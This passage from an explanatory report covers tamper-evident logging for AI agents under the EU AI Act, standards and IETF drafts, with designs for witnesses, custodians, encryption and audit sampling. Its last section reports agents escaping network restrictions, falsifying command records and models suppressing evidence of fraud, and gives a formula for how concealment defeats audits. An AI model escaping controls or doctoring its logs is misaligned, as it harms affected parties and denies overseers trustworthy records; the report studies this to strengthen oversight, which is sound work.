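The purchasing company has so far sealed its log and sent it to outside parties by choice. The EU's AI Act will require the operators of some AI systems to keep logs, but its logging articles don't require anyone to seal a log or give a copy to an outside party. Some technical drafts do, but they are voluntary.

### The AI Act's three logging articles

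The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces). They also include AI in certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that buys machine parts would probably fall outside both lists, in which case these articles would not require the purchasing company to keep a log. If the company also used AI to screen job applicants, the articles would apply to that system.

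The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the official wording. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- recognising when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially
- monitoring by the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it
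- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

An agent's operator is usually its deployer, and also its provider if it built the agent for its own use.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment system, for example, has to work out which events are relevant. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

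Providers must keep the logs they control under Article 19 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*), and deployers must do the same under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, sets a different rule. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

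The six-month minimum may be too short for a dispute. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, a deployer that kept its logs for only six will no longer have them.

### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The EU postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

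The Regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26, but some systems may be exempt. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers every unit of a model if at least one was on the market before that date. A provider that sells its first recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without adding a log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

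The European Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. AI in machinery moves to the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend so that equivalent requirements apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether an unsealed log is good enough

Article 12 does not require tamper evidence, and none of the three articles requires an outside party to hold the log. Under these articles, a deployer could keep its log in an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit. The amended Act allows fines for giving incorrect or misleading information to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems. These fines discourage an operator from handing over an edited log only if the operator expects the AI Office to notice the edit.

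*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum by the developer of an open logging tool, argues that such logs are weak evidence. People usually request a log when they have stopped trusting the operator, for instance in a dispute 18 months after the event. Even a complete, intact log may prove nothing to them, because it is the operator's account of its own conduct. More detail doesn't help, since an outsider can't check that either.

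The developer concludes that the Act in effect requires records that a stranger can verify. That goes beyond the text, although a European draft standard partly supports this reading. The draft explains traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough for an authority to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. An authority can't verify this from a log it has good reason to distrust.

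The developer's own remedy gives each action a signed, numbered receipt that anyone can check with independent software. But the operator has the signing key, so it can change a receipt and sign it again. Outsiders need an earlier receipt or checkpoint to detect the change.

The case against a general requirement is that it could burden companies disproportionately. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the burden on companies was heavier than expected, and it wants the Act to be proportionate for small and medium-sized firms. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies, acknowledges that logging also slows systems down and takes up storage. Article 12 requires logs mostly to help find faults, and a deployer checking whether a recruitment system is getting less accurate has little reason to tamper with its own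 log.

This is a good argument against making every deployer pay for seven full copies, which would also spread applicants' personal data. It is a much weaker argument against checkpoints, which take very little space and reveal almost nothing about the entries. Beshane's test showed that sealing the log also takes little computing time. Most of the expense would come from managing keys, finding a reliable witness and investigating alarms. Lawmakers could limit this expense by requiring outside checkpoints only for systems whose decisions people are likely to contest.

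### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Standards could add what the Act leaves out. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the matching requirements of the Act. Two standards on logging are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act.

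Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft. A project page from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence* (2026), now gives the international text a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft, so the international text is probably finished or close to it. National bodies have been reviewing prEN 18229-1 since 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after that stage was due. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would give providers about six months before the first duties apply.

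Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 uses all three for integrity:

- An organisation shall identify its requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality.
- It should record entries in a way that preserves the integrity of the data over time.
- Its logging can include checks that nobody has tampered with the log.

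So an organisation has to consider integrity, but checking for tampering is optional. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the later final draft, and its abstract doesn't mention integrity.

The November draft also has a clause on third-party access. Access is less useful than holding a copy, because an auditor who can only read the operator's current log has no earlier version to compare it with.

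The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), would lengthen log retention for systems that could cause irreversible harm. Their logs would have to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft has a clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", but the free preview shows only the heading, and the full text must be bought. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, a summary from a German engineering association, lists the draft's main topics and doesn't mention tampering.

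The European draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than the absence of later changes. Under that definition, a log that omits a payment lacks integrity, even though its seal would still pass verification. An auditor who reads that a supplier's logs "ensure integrity" should ask which meaning the supplier intends.

### Three internet drafts

Three proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) go further than the Act. All are internet drafts, which expire after six months unless their writers replace them sooner, as they can at any time. A "MUST" in such a draft applies only to software that claims to follow the draft. Zhao and colleagues stress that it creates no legal duty.

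AIMS, a draft on how AI agents get permission to act, has the most formal standing, because an IETF working group has adopted it. Zhao and colleagues quote its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". They also find that its seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A minimal entry for the company's payment could therefore omit both the supplier and the amount. Its seal would show whether anyone had changed the entry, but nobody could tell from the entry whether the payment was for 4,800 or 480 euros.

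*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires an outside party to hold the records. SCITT stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, an IETF design for public records of signed statements. The operator signs a record of each "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data, and sends it to an independent "evidence custodian". In the purchasing log, material actions would include the payment and the order but probably not the catalogue search. The custodian checks that each record continues the hash chain and returns a receipt. It must never delete records or show two readers different versions, and it must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour.

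This evidence custodian may know less than the custodians in the earlier examples. Each record must include hashes of the action's inputs and outputs, but readable summaries are optional. If the company omitted them, the custodian could show that an altered entry didn't match the registered hash but couldn't supply the original amount. Readers would also depend on one custodian's honesty. This version of the draft expired on 15 October 2026.

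*The Agent Record*, an IETF draft from August 2026, relies on witnesses rather than a consensus protocol. An organisation called a registry keeps the log and signs checkpoints, and the witnesses publish their own signatures where the registry can't change them. A log that passes every test but has no signature from an independent witness gets the verdict "consistent-unwitnessed", which checking software must not report as fully verified.

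One registry runs this design for more than 600 AI agents, with a new checkpoint every five minutes, but no outside developer has yet built a working checker from the draft alone. The project found in its own review that its program would accept forged proofs for logs of more than about 4.3 billion entries, because of an error in how it halved large numbers. The error has since been fixed, but it shows why readers need a second program written by someone else.

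The company and its supplier can make a draft's terms binding by contract. If they do, they should attach the dated version to the contract, since the draft may change or lapse before a dispute arises.

### Guidance from NIST

In the United States, NIST has issued voluntary guidance calling for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. A log can meet that standard even if the operator can alter it. Zhao and colleagues also examined a NIST draft on documentation, AI 300-1, which covers only datasets and models. The draft leaves whole AI systems, where questions about logs would arise, to future work.

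### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Requires recording? | Requires tamper evidence? | Requires an outside holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary; European version still a final draft | Yes | Not in the November 2025 draft, where tamper checks are optional | Has a clause on third-party access |
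| prEN 18229-1 | Draft under review | Yes | Has a clause on log protection | No clause on this in its table of contents |
| AIMS | Working-group draft; not binding | Yes, seven minimum fields | Yes | Zhao and colleagues cite no such rule |
| SCITT profile for AI agents | Individual draft; expired 15 October 2026 | Yes, every material action | Yes | Yes, one independent custodian |
| *The Agent Record* | Individual draft; expires 13 February 2027 | Yes for changes of keys; no list of agent actions | Yes | Witnesses, who hold only checkpoints, for the verdict "witnessed" |

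## Setting up and testing the arrangement for an AI system

Whichever of these rules apply, the company still has to decide how many outside parties it needs and what to send them. With eight entries, any arrangement uses few resources. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent buys for all the company's factories and writes a million 4-kilobyte entries a day, which is about 12 entries a second and 4 gigabytes a day.

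### Copies, witnesses or a mix

A custodian receives all 4 gigabytes each day, or nearly 1.5 terabytes a year. A witness that signs one checkpoint a minute receives 1,440 a day. After a year the log has 365 million entries, so each consistency proof needs up to 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A checkpoint and its proof together take about 1.2 kilobytes, so the witness receives about 1.7 megabytes a day.

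| Seven outside parties | Total sent per day | Can they restore a lost entry? |
|---|---|---|
| All keep full copies | 28 GB | Yes |
| All are witnesses | 12 MB | No |
| All sign checkpoints, and three also keep full copies | 12 GB | Yes |

Witnesses cannot restore lost entries because they hold only the log's root, which is 32 bytes long however large the log is. If a fire destroys the company's storage, seven witnesses can prove how many entries the log had and verify any copy that turns up, but they can't supply the amounts recorded in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among the limits of their design. A dishonest company can also take advantage of it. Instead of changing entry 5, the company can claim that the entry was lost.

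Signed checkpoints reduce the number of copies the company needs. LOCKSS recommends at least four because its libraries can only check their copies against one another's. An auditor with a signed checkpoint can verify a copy without comparing it to others, so one intact copy is enough. Suppose each custodian has an independent 5% chance of having lost its copy, or of refusing to hand it over, when someone needs it. With two custodians, both copies would be unavailable in one case in 400. With three, all the copies would be unavailable in one case in 8,000. With three or more copies, a shared cause such as a common cloud host is the bigger risk.

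Witnesses alone are reasonable if other parties already hold the important contents, as the bank and the supplier do for payments and orders, or if a lost entry would cause little harm. Full copies at all seven parties suit an archive that has to outlast its signing keys. For a log that may settle disputes within a few years, the mix of seven signatures and three copies is the best value.

The company can reduce the volume further by sending a custodian the hash of every entry but the full contents of only payments, orders and approvals. If those make up 5% of the log, the custodian receives 232 megabytes a day instead of 4 gigabytes and can still recompute every root. The contract should define the selected entries by type so that the company can't withhold the contents of individual entries it finds embarrassing.

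With a checkpoint every minute, up to about 700 entries at a time have no outside protection. The company can shorten the unprotected period for large payments by sending a checkpoint as soon as each payment is logged. It could also anchor every minute's root in a blockchain. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, that would cost about $9,900 a day on Ethereum itself, but $3.30 a day on one of the cheaper networks that settle their transactions on Ethereum.

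### Choosing the outside parties

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades a reviewer's independence from 0 to 3. A party that reviews its own work gets 0, a reviewer in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the reviewed party pays gets 2. A reviewer gets 3 only if a third party appoints and pays it and its access is enforceable. Most candidates for the purchasing log would get 2 at best, so the company should also look at what each one stands to gain.

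| Candidate | Interest in the log | What a readable copy would reveal | Who can pressure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer or supplier | Proof of what the agent ordered and paid | Prices from competing suppliers | The company, by taking its business elsewhere |
| Auditor | Fees and its reputation | Little that it couldn't request anyway | The company, if it pays the fees |
| Insurer | Fewer incidents, and grounds to contest a claim | Weak controls, which could raise the premium | Its reinsurers, and large clients |
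| Regulator | Enforcing the law | Possible breaches outside its inquiry | Ministers and courts |
| Cloud provider | Fees | Everything | Courts in several countries |
| Rival developer | Exposing a competitor's misconduct | Prompts, prices and methods | Its owners, or the company through a mutual favour |
| Public witness | Its reputation or a public mission | Nothing, as it receives only checkpoints | Its funders and its host |

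None of these parties is neutral, but their interests conflict, which makes a conspiracy harder. The supplier has no reason to help the company change 4,800 to 480, and a rival would probably want to report the attempt. A rival might also spitefully refuse to sign, but with a quorum of five out of seven the log can continue without it. Mutual arrangements are more dangerous because two developers who witness each other's logs each have a reason to overlook the other's changes.

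The auditor, the insurer and a storage provider could keep encrypted copies and sign checkpoints, while the supplier, a rival developer and two public witnesses could sign checkpoints but not keep copies. All seven have to pass the independence tests for shared software, hosts and owners. The storage provider also counts as an outside party only if the company can't delete or replace the files through its own account. A regulator may have no mandate to run a server for one company, but the company can send it a signed checkpoint every month. Until public witnesses offer a full service, named organisations under contract are safer.

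Some of these parties already have a reason to take part. Brian Kuan, who wrote the logging package Halo-record, told Help Net Security that vendors of AI agents adopt such logs because it "closes deals" with customers' security teams. He also said that insurers are starting to ask about tamper-evident logs, and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires them. Kuan plans to sell a witness service, so he stands to gain from this demand. He says most current users of his package are engineers and researchers trying it out.

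### Keeping the contents private

If the company encrypts each entry with its own key, custodians can store and compare entries they can't read. A million random keys a day take only 32 megabytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid storing them by deriving all the keys from one master key. Their software groups entries into batches called epochs:

```
epoch key = derive(master key, epoch number)
entry key = derive(epoch key, entry identifier)
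```

The derivation works in one direction only, so an auditor who receives the key to entry 5 can't compute the epoch key or the key to any other entry. But if a court obtains an epoch key, it can open every entry in that epoch.

To disclose entry 5 without revealing the rest of the day's million entries, the company sends the auditor the encrypted entry, its key and an inclusion proof. The auditor decrypts the entry, checks that it matches the hash in the log, and follows the proof to a checkpoint with at least five signatures.

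Hashes can leak short or predictable contents. Suppose a custodian has the hash of the amount in entry 5 and knows the manager's limit was 5,000 euros. There are only 500,000 possible amounts in cents, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within seconds to find the match. The company should therefore add a salt, a long random number, to the data before hashing and store the salt with the encrypted entry. Nobody can test guesses without the salt. If the software salts and hashes each field separately, the company can also prove the amount to a tax inspector without naming the supplier.

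Passwords and access keys should never reach the log. Halo-record searches for them by pattern matching, so it can miss formats its patterns don't cover. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that also signs a record of what its scanner removed and where. After a fix to its rules, the scanner removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left all nine harmless decoys in place. The signature proves that the scanner reported those removals, but a validly signed record could still contain a credential of a type the scanner doesn't detect.

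### Deleting an entry without breaking the seal

Entry 4 names the manager who approved the purchase. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can in some cases require a company to erase their data. There are exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so the company may be able to keep entry 4 while a dispute is possible. Zhang suggests that logging duties under the AI Act may override some erasure requests too, though that wouldn't help with a purchasing log outside the Act's high-risk rules. If the company does have to erase the entry, it can proceed as follows:

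1. It destroys every copy of the entry's key and salt, including any that another party holds in reserve.
2. It tells the custodians to delete the encrypted entry and keep its hash.
3. It adds a new entry that gives the number of the deleted one, the legal reason and the person who authorised the deletion.

The tree depends only on the hash, so every root and proof still verifies. An auditor sees a documented gap where entry 4 was. A custodian that uses write-once storage can't carry out the second step until the lock expires, so until then the erasure depends on the key having been destroyed. A dishonest company could use the same procedure to delete the record of an awkward payment, so someone outside the company, such as the auditor, should have to approve each deletion.

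Derived keys make deletion harder, because a company that destroys only the key to entry 4 can derive it again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the company to destroy or replace the epoch's key material. By the same logic, it must also destroy the master key, because the epoch key can be derived from it. Separate random keys are simpler for any log that contains personal data. *Right to History* proposes per-person keys for the same purpose, but Zhang hasn't implemented them.

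Lawyers disagree about whether the remaining hash is personal data. European data protection authorities have generally treated hashing as pseudonymisation, because the hash still singles out one record and anyone who has the original can match the two. Others argue that data are personal only for someone with a realistic way to identify the person, and that a witness with the root of a million salted entries has no such way. The EU's Court of Justice moved towards the second position in September 2025, when it ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal for every recipient. The ruling helps witnesses more than it helps the company, which can link the hash to the manager as long as it has the entry or the salt.

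In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying the key leaves behind the hash and a readable record of the time and the name of the tool. If only one manager was on duty then, those details could identify the manager. The researchers offer key destruction as a practical measure and don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

### Three prototypes and their tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their prototype, Agent Flight Recorder, on simulated logs of 10,000 entries. They carried out each kind of attack at ten positions, including the last two entries, and measured how often each layer of protection revealed it.

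| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and outside roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes to the final entry because there is no later entry to check it against. The test edits left the later hashes unchanged, so the 90% figure applies to an attacker who doesn't recompute them.

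The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, or 48 seconds of computing for the example's million entries. Its structured fields made the log easier to search. A plain text search for checks on a destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The prototype can't detect an action that bypasses the recorder, or an entry that someone suppresses before the software seals the batch.

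Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten scenarios in which agents decide whether to release software. NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering in the test, and it recorded every model call and every call made through a common protocol for connecting models to tools. But it captured only about 65% of the evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of events. The evaluation also found six defects. One had silently left three types of evidence out of the record, and the evaluation found it only by comparing the record with a list of the expected evidence.

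NovaFabric also drops entries when its local buffer is full, to avoid delaying the agent. That is acceptable for catalogue searches but not for payments. In a separate test, 314 machines in ten regions sent records to one server, which lost none but accepted at most about 62 a second. That is enough for the example's average of 12 a second, though bursts could exceed it. NovaFabric is designed to let outsiders verify its records with standard tools, but none has tried yet.

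PunkGo, the prototype in *Right to History*, passed much smaller tests. Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the entry's inclusion proof then failed. In another test, agents attempted 20 actions, five of them forbidden. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted actions and blocked the others without recording them, so an auditor would not learn that an agent had tried to exceed its permissions. A separately written checker accepted all ten inclusion proofs and confirmed that a 15-entry log extended a 10-entry log.

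PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, but it slows down as the log grows because it reloads every stored hash whenever it adds an entry. A trial with 100,000 entries proved impractical, and the purchasing agent, which produces a million entries a day, would reach that number in less than two and a half hours. PunkGo also doesn't yet send its roots to anyone outside, and it records what agents report without checking it.

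The tampering tests for all three prototypes ran on the developers' own machines. The tests show that the software detects certain changes, but not that an insurer or a supplier would notice the alarm and know what to do.

### The acceptance test

The company should have someone attack the arrangement before relying on it. The auditor is a good choice, as long as it doesn't tell the other parties the date. The attacks need a test log with its own signing key.

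| Planted fault | Expected alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An edited entry, with all later hashes recomputed | Witnesses refuse the next checkpoint, and custodians compute a different root | Save every version, locate the entry, and restore it from a copy that matches the old checkpoint |
| An entry deleted from the middle | The same, even if the tester adds a new entry to keep the count right | The same, and check who had access to the storage |
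| A cut-off end | The new checkpoint has a lower entry count than the last signed one | Restore the entries from a custodian, and compare anything newer with the bank's records |
| A split view, with one version sent to four parties and another to three | Neither version reaches five signatures | Collect both signed checkpoints, send them to all seven parties, and stop relying on the log |
| A lost signing key | No new checkpoint arrives within the agreed minute | Close the log at its last checkpoint and start a new one, with the old root as its first entry |
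| A lost decryption key | A routine attempt to open some random old entries fails | Recover the key from the outside party that holds a spare |
| A silent custodian | It misses two polls in a row | Count it as absent, never as agreeing, and replace it after an agreed period |

Lost decryption keys are easy to overlook because every hash and signature still verifies without them, so the company should decrypt a few random entries every month using only the spare key. A replacement custodian has to check the old entries it receives against old signed checkpoints.

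The tester should plant edits at the beginning, middle and very end of a batch. Thirty edits at random positions are a reasonable minimum. If the parties catch all 30, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten edits of that kind. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would require them to catch all of about 300 edits. The test should also include ordinary days with no planted fault to check for false alarms, since staff soon ignore a system that raises them.

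One planted fault, a payment that the tester makes but the software never logs, should set off no alarm among the seven parties. Only a comparison with a second writer's records, such as the bank's, can reveal it, so the company should run that comparison as part of the test.

The company should also delete its own test log and rebuild it from one custodian's copy. It should find out how fast the custodian's connection is before a lawsuit, because a year's entries from the real log would take more than three hours to transfer at a gigabit per second and more than thirty at a tenth of that speed.

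### How often to check

Computers can check every checkpoint, because verifying signatures and hashes takes very little computation. Checking whether entries are true requires people or AI models, which is expensive. One intrusion in July 2026 involved roughly 17,600 actions, and Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one a minute would need 12 days without a break to read them all. At that pace, a single day of the purchasing log would take almost two years. AI models read faster, but Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's investigation of the same incident spent about $400,000 on them.

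The company therefore has to read a sample. If one entry in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If only one entry in the million is false, the chance is 0.3%. Software should match every payment against the bank's records, so that the people reading the sample can focus on questions that need judgement, such as whether a message really approved a purchase.

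Random checks may also deter misconduct, but only under certain conditions. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and also chooses how much effort to spend on hiding the second. Its developer sets the rate of audits and writes the penalty for a violation into the agent's training objective. In simplified form, the audit rate that deters the agent from a given plan is:

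```
audit rate = (gain - cost of hiding) / (chance that an audit finds it × penalty)
```

The audit rate has to be high enough to deter the violation however the agent hides it. In this invented example, the violation is worth 10 to the agent and the penalty is 1,000.

| What the agent does | Cost of hiding | Chance that an audit finds it | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0 | 90% | 1.1% |
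| Rewrites its command history | 2 | 40% | 2% |
| Erases the only log | 3 | 0% | No rate is enough |

If the agent can erase the only log, the formula divides by zero, and neither constant audits nor an enormous penalty will help. Outside copies prevent this, and auditing 2% of the agent's actions is then enough, provided the penalty is large. If the agent can lose only a task reward worth 10, the required audit rate in the second row rises to 200%, which is impossible.

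Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits deter every type of agent in their model if three conditions hold: the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out beforehand what the auditor will check, and the developer can make the penalty as large as necessary. They also show that when auditing gets stricter, agents that still break the rules hide their actions better, so auditors may catch a smaller share of violations. So a company that sees fewer alarms after doubling its audits can't assume that its agent is behaving better.

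The July 2026 intrusion illustrates the conditions. In OpenAI's internal security tests, agents escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some developed ways to make a record of commands show actions they hadn't taken. According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation survived, but the other two conditions failed. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would have lost them no more than the credit for the task. The grading method was also fixed in advance, so they could benefit from learning about it.

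This is a theoretical model, and a penalty written into a training objective may not change what a real agent prefers. The purchasing company also can't add such a penalty if it uses somebody else's AI model. It can still meet the other two conditions. It can keep the agent from deleting or rewriting its log, and shouldn't rely on the agent's good behaviour to protect it. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 recent models a scenario in which hiding fraud and harm would protect a company's profits, and most of them suppressed the evidence.

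The auditor should wait until at least five parties have signed the day's last checkpoint, then draw the sample using a random number that nobody could have known earlier. This keeps the agent from learning beforehand what the auditor will check, and neither the agent nor the company can then change the chosen entries without contradicting a signed root. Gans and Holden add that violations become less attractive if an agent gets credit for stopping when it can't complete a task properly. The purchasing agent should therefore score better for reporting that no supplier meets the approved limit than for placing an order that exceeds it.
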